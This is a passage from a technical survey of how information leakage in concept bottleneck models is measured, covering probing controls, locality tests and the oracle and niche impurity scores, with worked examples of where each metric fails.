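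*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind for a language model's internal states, with one random label for each position in a chain of reasoning. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe detects more than position. The real probes' AUC is higher than the second control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. The equivalent for birds would shuffle annotations within each species, which would require annotations of individual photographs, because shuffling species-level labels within a species changes nothing.

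Low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its representations. The method reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, which suggested poor selectivity, but comparisons with randomly initialised models suggested the opposite. One explanation is that the representation contains word identity, so success on random tags does not come from the probe alone. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

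Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They count the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations. In one version, online coding, the sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, retraining on all the labels sent so far before each new block.

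Suppose there are 1,000 images and half of them show the concept. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If a probe trained on them has a log loss of 0.3 bits per label on the other 900, those take 270 bits, for a total of 370. If the probe instead learns nothing until it has trained on 500 examples and then reaches the same loss, the total is 500 + 150 = 650 bits, even though the final accuracy could be identical.

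On the lowest layer of ELMo, a standard probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, so the real tags were much easier to learn. For leakage, one could compare the code length given a score with the code length given the true concept. The banded scores described earlier would have a long code, because a probe would have to learn 32 narrow bands before it could predict the other concepts. Control tasks and description length are still used mostly in language-model research and little in leakage studies.

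### Changing the image instead of training a probe

A different kind of test checks which parts of an image affect a concept score. A saliency map assigns each pixel a number for its influence on the score. The simplest version uses the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up these derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

Margeloiu and colleagues applied saliency methods to CBMs trained on CUB. In both a joint and an independent model, the maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They showed only a few example images, without a numerical score, and suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby et al., 2023) used another method and found that many concept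 scores depended on the bird's eye, and that models could predict bill length without seeing the bill.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, replaced visual inspection with measurements. They define a concept's local region, *L*ⱼ(*x*), as the smallest part of input *x* that fully determines concept *j*. A model respects locality if changes outside this region leave the concept's score alone. They test this in three ways:

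- Locality leakage is the largest change in the score, |*g*(*x*′)ⱼ − *g*(*x*)ⱼ|, that any altered input *x*′ can cause while matching *x* inside the local region. They search for the worst alteration and average over concepts.
- Locality intervention takes the same maximum over other images in the dataset that have the same true value for concept *j*.
- Locality masking covers part of the image and records the change in the score. A local model should react strongly when the mask hides the concept's own region and hardly at all when it hides another concept's region.

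If the score for "the left shape is a square" is 0.95, and some pattern on the right side of the image can lower it to 0.15, the locality leakage for that concept is 0.80.

The first experiment used synthetic images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so the shape at one position gave no information about the others. Every model in the comparison of network depths predicted all concepts perfectly, yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 at every depth and above 0.9 for encoders with seven layers. This metric alters pixels that are irrelevant to a concept, and the resulting images can look like nothing in the dataset. A high value therefore shows that a concept's score is sensitive to irrelevant pixels, but doesn't imply that the score carries extra information on ordinary images. Probe-based impurity scores for the same kind of models were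 low at every depth.

Locality intervention avoids unnatural images, but it also counts ordinary mistakes, since a wrong prediction differs greatly from a right one. The score fell as the training data covered more combinations of concepts. When the data covered half the available combinations, the score was 0.06 on synthetic images with eight shapes and 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with concepts such as "bowl".

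| Dataset and model | Locality leakage | Change when masking the concept's region | Change when masking another region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic, CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB, CBM | not measured | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, CEM | not measured | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, CBM | not measured | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On CUB, hiding the relevant part of the bird changed the score barely more than hiding an unrelated part. On the synthetic images, which model appears more local depends on the test. Raman and colleagues emphasise the CEM's lower locality leakage, but the ordinary CBM did better in the masking test. Hiding the relevant region changed the CBM's scores about ten times as much as hiding another region, while the CEM's scores changed almost equally in both cases.

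Later studies found similar insensitivity. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) measures how much of a concept's score remains after deleting the concept's region. Saralajew and colleagues cite a result of 87–90% for CBMs trained without human concept annotations. In their own test, they blurred the relevant part of the bird and compared the effect with blurring a random area or an unrelated part. A CEM's scores fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area and 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated part. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

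They also linked locality to leakage directly, by building an encoder that computes each concept score from a single image patch 33 pixels wide. A linear probe identified the species from its scores 42.8% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a similar encoder that could use the whole image. The patch encoder's concept accuracy was also lower, at 90.4% compared with 95.8%. Much of the species information in ordinary scores therefore seems to come from beyond a small patch, although the two encoders may differ in other ways.

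With species-level labels, the highest activation was near the correct part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The species determines every label, and the head is a good clue to the species, so a model can predict body concepts from the head. Training on individual annotations changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

A score can leak even if it depends only on the right part of the image. In the earlier woodpecker example, the probability of "solid breast pattern" separated two species that the yes-or-no concept could not. An encoder could compute that probability entirely from the breast, because the orange dots are there.

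## The oracle impurity score

The oracle impurity score (OIS) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compares how well each representation predicts the concepts with how well the true concepts predict one another.

### Two matrices of AUCs

For a model with *k* concepts, the calculation starts by training a probe for every pair (*i*, *j*) to predict true concept *j* from the representation of concept *i*. The AUCs of these probes on held-out examples form the purity matrix, π(*ĉ*, *c*). Its diagonal entries measure how well each representation predicts its own concept, and the off-diagonal entries measure how well it predicts the other concepts. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' implementation, each probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units. They train it on 80% of the test set and measure its AUC on the remaining 20%.

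The oracle matrix, π(*c*, *c*), comes from the same procedure with the true concepts in place of the representations. Its diagonal entries are all 1, because a concept predicts itself perfectly. OIS is the scaled distance between the two matrices:

OIS = (2/*k*) · ‖π(*ĉ*, *c*) − π(*c*, *c*)‖_F.

The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. AUCs normally lie between 0.5 and 1, so each entry of the difference is at most 0.5 and the norm is at most *k*/2. The factor 2/*k* therefore gives a score between 0 and 1. OIS is twice the root mean square of the *k*² differences, so an OIS of 0.1 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.05 in AUC.

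Subtracting the oracle matrix accounts for natural correlations between concepts. Suppose black wings and black tails often occur together, and the true value of one predicts the other with an AUC of 0.8. A pure score for black wings then also predicts black tails with an AUC of 0.8. This matches the oracle entry, so the difference is zero, whereas comparing it with a baseline of 0.5 would make it look like a leak. If the AUC were 0.9, only the additional 0.1 would count as impurity. If it were 0.6, the score would have lost some of the real correlation, and OIS would count the gap of 0.2 as impurity too.

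Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, found that OIS was slightly lower for CBMs trained on images of poker cards than for those trained on images of random cards. They suggest that the poker models had learned relations between concepts that exist in that dataset, which OIS does not penalise. However, OIS cannot show how a model arrived at such a relation. If black wings and black tails always occurred together, a model that used only the tail to predict both would match the oracle matrix perfectly.

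The number of probes grows with the square of the number of concepts, so CUB's 112 concepts require 112² = 12,544 probes per matrix. The oracle matrix depends only on the dataset, so the same matrix works for every model. For binary concepts, calculating it doesn't require probes, because a probe with a binary input has only two possible outputs. The AUC for predicting concept *j* from concept *i* is then ½(1 + |P(*c*ᵢ=1|*c*ⱼ=1) − P(*c*ᵢ=1|*c*ⱼ=0)|), which requires only counts.

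In Case A, the first score encodes two independent concepts and the second encodes only its own. A probe that reads the scores perfectly gives the following matrices.

| | Predicting concept 1 | Predicting concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 1 | 1 |
| Second score | 0.5 | 1 |
| True concept 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| True concept 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The matrices differ by 0.5 in one entry, so the norm of their difference is 0.5 and OIS = (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5. Unlike ICL, the matrix shows the direction of the leak, from the second concept into the first score.

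*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives the formula without the square root. Without the root, Case A would score 0.25 and the maximum would be *k*/2 instead of 1. The omission is probably a mistake, because the same passage describes an OIS of 1 as complete misalignment.

### Errors and noise also count as impurity

Consider a hard model with five independent concepts, each present in half of all images. It predicts every concept with 95% accuracy, and its errors are random. Each prediction then has an AUC of 0.95 for its own concept, compared with 1 in the oracle matrix, and 0.5 for every other concept, the same as in the oracle matrix. The difference consists of five diagonal entries of 0.05, so

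OIS = (2/5) × √(5 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.045.

Nothing has leaked, and the score is above zero only because information about each concept is missing. If all five scores were coin flips, each diagonal entry would differ by 0.5 and OIS would be 0.45, almost as high as for the leak in Case A. This is partly deliberate, since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intended OIS to measure both the unwanted information a representation encodes and the information it lacks. A high OIS is therefore evidence of leakage only if the model also predicts its concepts well.

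Concept errors contribute less to the score as the number of concepts grows, because the diagonal makes up a smaller share of the matrix. With 112 independent concepts, errors at 95% accuracy would add only 0.009.

Estimation noise does not shrink in this way. When a binary prediction of one balanced concept is tested against an unrelated balanced concept on *n* examples, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√*n*), or 0.02 for 600 examples. OIS squares the errors, so positive and negative ones do not cancel. An error of about 0.02 in each off-diagonal difference would give a perfect five-concept model an OIS of 0.036 and raise the 95% model's OIS from 0.045 to 0.057.

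An OIS slightly above zero is normal. Raman and colleagues tested encoders of different depths on images with two shapes, and OIS was between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth. They took this to mean that the concept scores were not impure.

### A test with hand-made scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested OIS on scores they constructed themselves, so they knew which ones leaked. They generated 3,000 examples with five mildly correlated binary concepts and built two sets of scores. For the pure set, they drew each score at random from between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and from between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent, so the position within the interval had no meaning. The impure set consisted of the banded scores described earlier, which use the same two intervals but encode the other four concepts in the position. Both sets have 100% concept accuracy.

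They also computed four metrics from disentanglement research, which studies representations whose components each capture one independent property of the data. A lower OIS is better, while higher values are better for the other four.

| Metric (%) | Pure scores | Impure scores |
|---|---|---|
| OIS | 4.69 | 22.58 |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | 99.93 | 99.93 |
| SAP | 48.74 | 48.83 |
| R⁴ | 99.95 | 99.95 |
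| DCI disentanglement | 99.99 | 99.50 |

OIS rose almost fivefold. MIG, SAP and R⁴ did not distinguish the two sets, and DCI fell by less than half a point, although the drop was statistically significant.

The four metrics missed the leak for different reasons. For each concept, MIG finds the two scores that have the most mutual information with it and measures the difference between those two amounts. With exact mutual information, MIG would have fallen from nearly 100% to zero, because every impure score determines every concept. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated mutual information with a histogram of 20 bins between 0 and 1. Each bin is 0.05 wide, the same width as the interval that holds the 16 bands. All the bands for "present" therefore fell into one bin and all the bands for "absent" into another, which erased the leaked information. A histogram with 320 bins would have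 kept the bands separate. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of mutual information are sensitive to such settings, so this result counts against the estimator more than against MIG.

SAP also compares the two most predictive scores for each concept, typically with a linear model. Such a model can separate scores near 0 from scores near 1, but it can make little use of a pattern that alternates between narrow bands. R⁴ uses non-linear models, but it also measures how well the concept predicts the score. Almost all of a score's variation comes from whether it is near 0 or near 1, and another concept's presence does little to predict that, so the leak barely affects R⁴.

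DCI measures how important each score is to a predictor that has access to all of them. This predictor can identify black wings perfectly by applying a single threshold to the black-wings score, so it doesn't have to decode the same information from the fine digits of another score. OIS detects the leak because each of its probes receives only one representation.

The test shows that OIS can detect a severe leak that leaves concept accuracy unchanged, though the size of the score depends on the probe. An OIS of 22.58% corresponds to a typical AUC of about 0.71 for predicting another concept, compared with 0.58 from the true concepts. An unlimited probe would reach an AUC of 1, giving an OIS of about 75%. The pure scores' OIS of 4.69% corresponds to a typical AUC gap of 0.026, about what noise would produce with 600 held-out examples.

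### Results on trained models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CBMs with logits generally had a higher OIS than CBMs with probabilities. They attribute this to the wider range of values a logit can take. On dSprites, the two had similar concept accuracy, so concept errors are unlikely to explain the difference. Some of it may come from the probe, because a neural network can pick up small differences between confident scores more easily from logits.

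The evidence on small encoders is harder to interpret. On TabularToy with independent concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that OIS rose as they reduced the number of hidden units in the encoder, and rose less when they shrank the label predictor instead. They suggest that a small network may have to use its concept representations to carry information beyond the concepts themselves. But concept accuracy also fell, which raises OIS even without a leak. With three independent concepts, a hard model whose accuracy dropped from 100% to 80% would go from an OIS of 0 to 0.23. Separating the two effects would require the off-diagonal entries of the purity matrix.

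Their experiment with background colours avoids this problem. They trained two identical CBMs on dSprites, one on the original images and one on a version where 75% of the images had a background shade matched to the label. On clean test images, both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the second predicted the label poorly and had a higher OIS. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conjecture that the second model's concept scores had encoded the background. OIS has no entry for background colour, so this encoding could raise the score only through the background's relationship to the concepts. That is plausible because the shade identifies the label, and each dSprites label determines three of the five concepts.

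Most surprisingly, concept whitening uses concept labels, yet its representations were at least as impure as those of methods that learn without them. Using the full grid of activations for each concept gave a higher OIS than reducing the grid to a single number, as expected if the grid holds more information. Mahinpei and colleagues had already shown that features from concept whitening reveal other concepts, so at least some of this impurity is probably leakage. On datasets with correlated concepts, whitening could also raise OIS by removing correlations that the true concepts have.

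For methods without concept labels, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues first assigned a representation to each concept by repeatedly matching the concept and representation with the highest AUC among those still unmatched. Two methods that discover concepts from the task labels had a relatively high OIS, which the researchers attribute to a poor match between the discovered concepts and the annotated ones. In these cases, OIS probably reflects missing information at least as much as leakage.

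### Objections and possible remedies

OIS is still used to measure impurity, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). Parisini and colleagues argue that it is unsuitable for comparing models. They computed it for hard CBMs, which they consider free of leakage by construction, and found scores well above zero on every dataset. These scores were comparable to those of models with substantial leakage.

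This is partly by definition, because hard models make concept errors and OIS counts them. CTL and ICL were close to zero for the same models, but clipping sets a loss of information to zero, so these scores would not change with most concept errors. The objection still holds if one wants to measure leakage alone. One could address this by computing OIS twice for the same model, once on its soft scores and once on the rounded ones. Concept errors would affect both values, so a large difference between them would suggest that the finer digits carry information.

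Parisini and colleagues also found that OIS varied widely when they evaluated the same model repeatedly, which they attribute to the randomness of training neural networks as probes. They compared pairs of models that had almost identical accuracy, but one model in each pair responded much worse to interventions. The confidence intervals for OIS were too wide to distinguish the models in a pair, while CTL and ICL separated them clearly.

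The small number of test examples probably contributes as well. Their TabularToy test set has 1,000 examples, and they ran the original OIS code with its default settings. If that means the usual 80/20 split, each AUC is measured on 200 examples, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.035. Their skin-lesion dataset, HAM10K, would leave about 130. CTL and ICL use a nearest-neighbour estimator that needs no training, so repeated calculations give similar results even if those results are inaccurate.

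More data or better use of the same data would reduce the noise. With five-fold cross-validation, each of the 1,000 TabularToy examples would be used once for testing, and the standard deviation would fall to about 0.016. Averaging the AUC matrices before calculating the norm would work better than averaging several OIS values, because each OIS value already contains the upward bias from squaring. For CUB, either cross-validation or averaging would multiply an already large number of probes.

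Limited evidence suggests that OIS agrees with other measures despite its noise. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) developed a separate robustness measure for concept representations. The paper compared only two methods, but on most datasets the one that did better on this measure also had the lower OIS.

Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, measured how much of OIS comes from the diagonal. Their models assess lung nodules on CT scans using six radiologist-rated concepts, such as how spiky or lobed a nodule is. In five versions of the model, 54% to 60% of the squared OIS came from representations that predicted their own concepts poorly. Parveen and Zia therefore report the diagonal separately, along with an excess score, which is the average off-diagonal AUC minus the corresponding oracle average.

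In one comparison, Parveen and Zia gave each concept its own group of features instead of letting all concepts share them. The excess fell from −0.006 to −0.030, while OIS barely changed, from 0.347 to 0.349. They describe this as a reduction in leakage that OIS misses. But the excess was already negative before the change, which means that the features predicted other concepts slightly less well than the true concepts do. Under the definition of OIS, moving further below the oracle adds impurity, so the disagreement is partly about what to measure.

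An excess near zero can also conceal a leak. In Parveen and Zia's final model, the features predicted their own concept with an average AUC of 0.694 and other concepts with 0.685. The oracle average for other concepts is 0.680, so the excess is only 0.005. But the oracle figure describes a representation that contains its own concept perfectly. For a binary prediction whose errors are unrelated to the other concepts, the expected AUC for another concept is

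0.5 + 2 × (0.694 − 0.5) × (0.680 − 0.5) ≈ 0.57.

The calculation is rough because the features are not binary and these are averages, but 0.685 is far above 0.57. Each group of features probably contains general information about the nodule that helps to predict all six concepts. Information missing about one concept and information leaked from others have almost cancelled, as they did for label excess in Case B. The off-diagonal entries of OIS have the same weakness. Parveen and Zia also report a version of the excess that adjusts for how well the features predict their own concept. This version would be zero for the binary prediction above and is 0.597 for this model.

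Parisini and colleagues also object that OIS does not measure leakage about the label, which they consider the main kind. In Case C, each score encodes its own concept and a bit that matters only for the label. The two matrices are identical, so OIS is 0 even though the scores together determine the label. In Case B, OIS reaches its maximum of 1 only because the score does not predict its concept, so replacing the score with a coin flip would also give an OIS of 1.

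The objection matters less when the concepts determine the label, because any extra label information in a score must then be information about the other concepts. OIS can detect this information if it helps to predict one of those concepts individually, as in Case A, but can miss information about combinations of them. Suppose the label is the parity of three independent concepts, and the first score encodes both its own concept and the label. A probe can then use this score to predict whether the second and third concepts agree, but not whether either is present, so its AUC for each of them is 0.5. A simple extension would be to train another probe to predict the label from each concept's score, and compare it with a probe that uses the true concept. In this example, the first score would predict the label perfectly, while its true concept would do no better than chance.

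## The niche impurity score

OIS tests one representation at a time, so it can miss information that is spread over several. Suppose the scores for nine other attributes each predict black wings correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of all nine is right about 73% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the niche impurity score (NIS) to detect this kind of impurity. It measures how well a classifier can predict a concept from all the representations that seem unrelated to it.

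### From correlations to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the absolute correlation between every representation and every true concept. If a representation is a vector, use the entry with the highest correlation.
2. Choose a threshold β between 0 and 1. A concept's niche consists of the representations whose correlation with it is above β.
3. Predict the concept from the representations outside its niche, and record the AUC. The classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units.
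4. Average the AUC over all concepts, then over all thresholds.

For *k* concepts, with AUCⱼ(β) as the result of step 3 for concept *j*,

NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/*k*) Σⱼ AUCⱼ(β) dβ.

In practice, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use 21 thresholds, spaced 0.05 apart, and join the results with straight lines. At β = 0 the niche contains nearly every representation, because measured correlations are almost never exactly zero, so the classifier has no inputs and its AUC is 0.5. At β = 1 the niche is empty and the classifier has every representation, including the concept's own.

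The definition describes "masking all entries" outside the niche, which could mean hiding them, but the niche must be the part hidden from the classifier. The formula gives the classifier the entries outside the niche, and the surrounding text describes the result as the predictive power of representations outside the niche. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* restates the metric the same way.

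NIS can detect leakage that is spread across several scores, which OIS can miss. In an example with three independent concepts and a random bit *r*, the first score encodes its own concept and *r*. The second encodes its own concept and whether *r* equals the third concept. The third score equals the third concept. Neither of the first two scores alone contains any information about the third concept, so OIS is 0. Together they determine it, so an ideal classifier predicts the third concept with an AUC of 1 without using the third score. The AUC for each of the other two concepts is 0.5, so NIS is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

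### Concept errors raise the score

A hard model might predict independent concepts, each present in half of all images, with 10% random errors per concept and no leakage. Each prediction would then have a correlation of 0.8 with its own concept and 0 with the others.

For thresholds below 0.8, a concept's own prediction is in its niche. The classifier has only unrelated predictions to work with, so its AUC is 0.5. Above 0.8, the prediction falls outside its own niche, and the classifier can use it to predict the concept with an AUC of 0.9. Therefore

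NIS = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

The excess over 0.5 comes entirely from the model's ability to predict a concept from that concept's own score, which is what a CBM is supposed to do.

With an error rate of *e*, the same calculation gives NIS = 0.5 + *e* − 2*e*². The score peaks at 0.625 when *e* is 25% and then falls. A model with 40% errors gets 0.58, the same as one with 10%, and a model that outputs coin flips gets a perfect 0.5. A low NIS can therefore mean that the representations are pure or that they contain very little information.

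Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared models that learn without concept labels, including variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Some versions received weak supervision from pairs of images that share at least one property. These versions had a lower NIS than the unsupervised ones, but their full representations also predicted the concepts less well. The researchers suggest that this weaker prediction, rather than greater purity, explains the lower NIS.

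### Why pure scores got 66%

In the test with hand-made scores described earlier, the pure set had an NIS of 66.25% and the impure set had 72.36%. The difference is statistically significant but small for two sets at opposite extremes, and the pure set's NIS is far above 50%.

Most of the pure set's excess comes from the natural correlation between the five true concepts, which is about 0.16 for each pair. When one concept is predicted, the scores for the other four are inside the niche at thresholds up to 0.15, so the AUC is 0.5. From 0.20 upwards they are outside it, and together they predict the concept with an AUC of about 0.65, as the true concepts would. The concept's own score has a correlation of over 0.999 with it, so the classifier receives that score only at a threshold of exactly 1. Averaging over the 21 thresholds gives an NIS of 0.63. The true concepts would get the same value,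 but NIS does not subtract it.

For the impure scores, an ideal classifier would reach an AUC of 1 once the other four scores were outside the niche, since any one of them encodes all five concepts. The NIS would then be 0.91. The two sets' scores could therefore differ by 28 percentage points, but with the actual classifier they differed by 6.

One reason is that the narrow bands holding the leaked information are hard for a small network to resolve. Another may be the way Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained the classifier. They describe a single network that predicts all the concepts, which suggests that they trained it once on all the representations and hid the niche afterwards. Such a network can learn to predict black wings from the black-wings score alone, without learning to decode the same information from the fine digits of other scores. It would then perform poorly once the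 black-wings score was hidden, however much leaked information the other scores contained.

### A more obvious leak can get a lower score

Parisini and colleagues found two problems with NIS on trained models. Like OIS, it was high for hard CBMs. In their pairs of models with similar accuracy, NIS was also lower, and therefore better, for the model with more leakage.

Concept errors and correlated concepts are enough to explain the high values for hard models. The wrong ranking is harder to explain, but the niche could cause it. If a score leaks another concept strongly enough to correlate with that concept, the score enters the concept's niche and the classifier no longer receives that score.

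In Case A, for example, the first score encodes both concepts in the four values 0.01, 0.04, 0.96 and 0.99. Its correlation with the second concept is only 0.03, so it is outside that concept's niche at nearly every threshold. With an ideal classifier, the average AUC is 0.98 for the second concept and 0.50 for the first, so NIS is 0.74.

If the four values are changed to 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, rounding still gives the correct first concept, and the score still determines both concepts, so it leaks as many bits as before. The leak is also easier to use, because the second concept now shifts the score by 0.3 instead of 0.03. But the score's correlation with the second concept rises to 0.51, which excludes the score from the classifier's inputs at about half of the thresholds. The average AUC for the second concept therefore falls to 0.74. The first concept's average rises to 0.57, because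 its own score now leaves the niche at thresholds above 0.86. NIS falls from 0.74 to 0.66.

In an extreme case, both scores of a two-concept model could be exact copies of the first concept. Both would then be in the first concept's niche at every threshold below 1, and neither would contain information about the second concept. NIS would still be 0.5, the value for a perfectly pure model, so detecting the problem would require another metric, such as concept accuracy.

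NIS does rank some models correctly, despite Parisini and colleagues' result. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found a higher NIS for the dSprites model that performed worse after interventions, and for the one they had trained on misleading background colours. Logits also usually had a higher NIS than probabilities, except on 3dshapes, where the expected difference did not appear. They suggest that this harder task forces both kinds of CBM to spread information over all their scores.

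### Recent results on birds and animals

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses NIS and OIS to test a training penalty on how much information concept predictions carry about the input. The table gives NIS on CUB for one of the paper's two versions of the penalty; the other gave similar results. The probabilistic CBM predicts a distribution for each concept, and the intervention-aware CEM receives simulated corrections during training.

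| NIS on CUB (%) | No penalty | With penalty | No penalty, random half of concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, independent | 65.2 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Hard CBM, joint | 65.0 | 59.5 | 73.1 |
| Soft CBM, joint | 66.3 | 62.3 | 74.2 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 62.3 | 60.0 | 60.9 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 64.2 | 59.8 | 75.0 |
| Intervention-aware CEM | 75.4 | 71.3 | 76.6 |

The penalty lowered NIS for all six models, and the paper concludes that it substantially reduces leakage. The size of the reduction is uncertain because most of these scores have a reported spread of one to two points, and the CEM's score without the penalty has a spread of 3.8 points.

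Without the penalty, the hard independent model and the soft joint model differ in NIS by only about one point, although the hard independent model should leak much less because the label never influences its encoder and rounding removes the fine digits. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, a hard model had an NIS of 63.0% with independent training and 58.0% with joint training, at the same concept accuracy. If NIS measured only leakage, it should have been lower with independent training.

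Removing concepts raised NIS for every model except the autoregressive CBM, whose NIS fell slightly while its OIS more than tripled. The paper removed concepts because an incomplete set encourages leakage. This does not apply to the hard independent model, whose encoder is never trained on the label, yet its NIS still rose by 6.6 points. At least part of the increase in the other models may therefore be unrelated to leakage.

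CUB's attributes make a high baseline likely. Some are present in as few as 10 of the 200 species, and errors on rare attributes raise the baseline more than errors on balanced ones. Suppose an attribute is present in 10% of images, and a hard model is 95% accurate, with as many misses as false alarms. The prediction's correlation with the attribute is 0.72 and its AUC is 0.86. Even if nothing leaks and all attributes are independent, NIS is 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.86 = 0.60.

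CUB's species-level attributes also largely determine one another, so with a strong classifier, even a leak-free model should have a very high NIS. The reported values are mostly between 60% and 75%, which probably reflects the weakness of the classifier as much as the purity of the models.

Some of the published numbers also need checking. The soft joint CBM's results on CUB, an OIS of 4.69 ± 0.43 and an NIS of 66.25 ± 2.31, are identical to those of the hand-made pure scores from 2023, which did not involve bird data. The AwA2 results for the unpenalised autoregressive and probabilistic CBMs are identical to their CUB results. On aPY, a third dataset with 32 object classes, every model's NIS with all concepts is within 0.1 points of its value on AwA2, far closer than the spread between runs suggests. The paper says it reports baselines at their originally published values, but this does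 not explain the matches. Until someone recomputes these figures, the three datasets provide less independent support for the penalty than they seem to.

### What a repaired version would need

The simplest fix is to hide a concept's own representation from the classifier at every threshold. The hard model with 10% errors would then correctly score 0.5. NIS also needs a baseline computed from the true values of whichever concepts the classifier receives. For the pure hand-made scores, the classifier and the baseline would both have an AUC of about 0.65 at most thresholds, so the difference would be zero.

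Concept errors could still conceal a leak, as they can in OIS, because lost information can cancel out leaked information. The remedy is the one used for conditional leakage, which is to give one classifier the true values as well as the representations. The measure for concept *j* would then be

AUC(*c*ⱼ from *C*₋ⱼ and *Ĉ*₋ⱼ) − AUC(*c*ⱼ from *C*₋ⱼ),

where −*j* means all concepts except *j*. With this baseline there is no need for a niche or a threshold, because the subtraction already accounts for natural correlations. In Case A, the difference would be 0.5 for the second concept and 0 for the first, however widely the four values were spaced. Each set of inputs would need its own trained classifier, which means two per concept, or 224 for CUB. That is still far fewer than the 12,544 probes in an OIS matrix.

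This version would have little to measure on CUB's species-level annotations, where the baseline is probably close to 1. It would be more informative on dSprites with independent concepts, where the baseline is 0.5.

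## How probe capacity and estimator choice change the result

OIS and NIS depend on trained networks, and CTL and ICL depend on estimates of mutual information. Both methods can underestimate or overestimate the information in a representation, and these errors can be as large as the differences between models.

### Wider probes can level off below the true value

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested how probe size affects OIS and NIS. They trained two CBMs on dSprites with independent concepts, one passing probabilities and one passing logits, and recomputed both metrics with hidden layers of different widths. OIS was nearly constant once each probe had at least 32 hidden units, and NIS was nearly constant once its classifier had at least 16 units per layer. They concluded that the metrics work in practice without tuning the probes.

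The flat curve shows that extra width made no difference on this dataset. However, the sweep varied only the number of hidden units, so the probes could still have missed some patterns. If wider probes trained in the same way miss the same patterns, the curve levels off below the true value.

One can calculate the true value for the hand-made impure scores described earlier. Each of the five concepts is present when a hidden normal variable is positive, and each pair of variables has a correlation of 0.25. Two variables are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(0.25)/(2π) = 0.290. Each is positive half the time, so a concept is present with probability 0.580 if another is present and 0.420 if the other is absent. The formula for binary concepts then gives an AUC of ½(1 + 0.580 − 0.420) = 0.580 for every off-diagonal entry of the oracle matrix.

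Every impure score determines all five concepts, so an unlimited probe would have an AUC of 1 for every entry. The 20 off-diagonal entries would each differ from the oracle by 0.420, and the diagonal would match it:

OIS = (2/5) × √(20 × 0.420²) ≈ 0.75.

The published value is 0.226, or 30% of that. Coarser probes must have missed some of the leaked information because it is in 16 narrow bands within each of two intervals. Each time a probe's resolution doubles, it can read one more concept from each score.

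| Finest detail the probe can resolve in each interval | OIS on the impure scores |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Halves | 0.38 |
| Quarters | 0.54 |
| Eighths | 0.65 |
| All 16 bands | 0.75 |

The published probes therefore recovered less than one would get by splitting each interval in half.

The reason is probably that the probe is hard to train, rather than that it has too few hidden units. A network with one input and 32 ReLU units computes a line with up to 32 bends. The hardest concept to read alternates between present and absent across all 32 bands, which requires at least 30 bends. The standard probe can only just represent that, and training has to put every bend in the right place. The line also needs a slope of about 640 to move the prediction from 27% to 73% within one band, which is 0.003 wide, while a newly initialised network has a slope of around 1. AUC depends only on how the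 predictions rank, so smaller swings would be enough, but they would be just as hard to position.

A decision tree would find this leak more easily, because it uses only the order of the scores and, with 2,400 training examples, would have about 75 in each band. Replacing the scores with their ranks would also help a neural network find it, because this removes the empty gap between 0.05 and 0.95 and makes each band about ten times wider.

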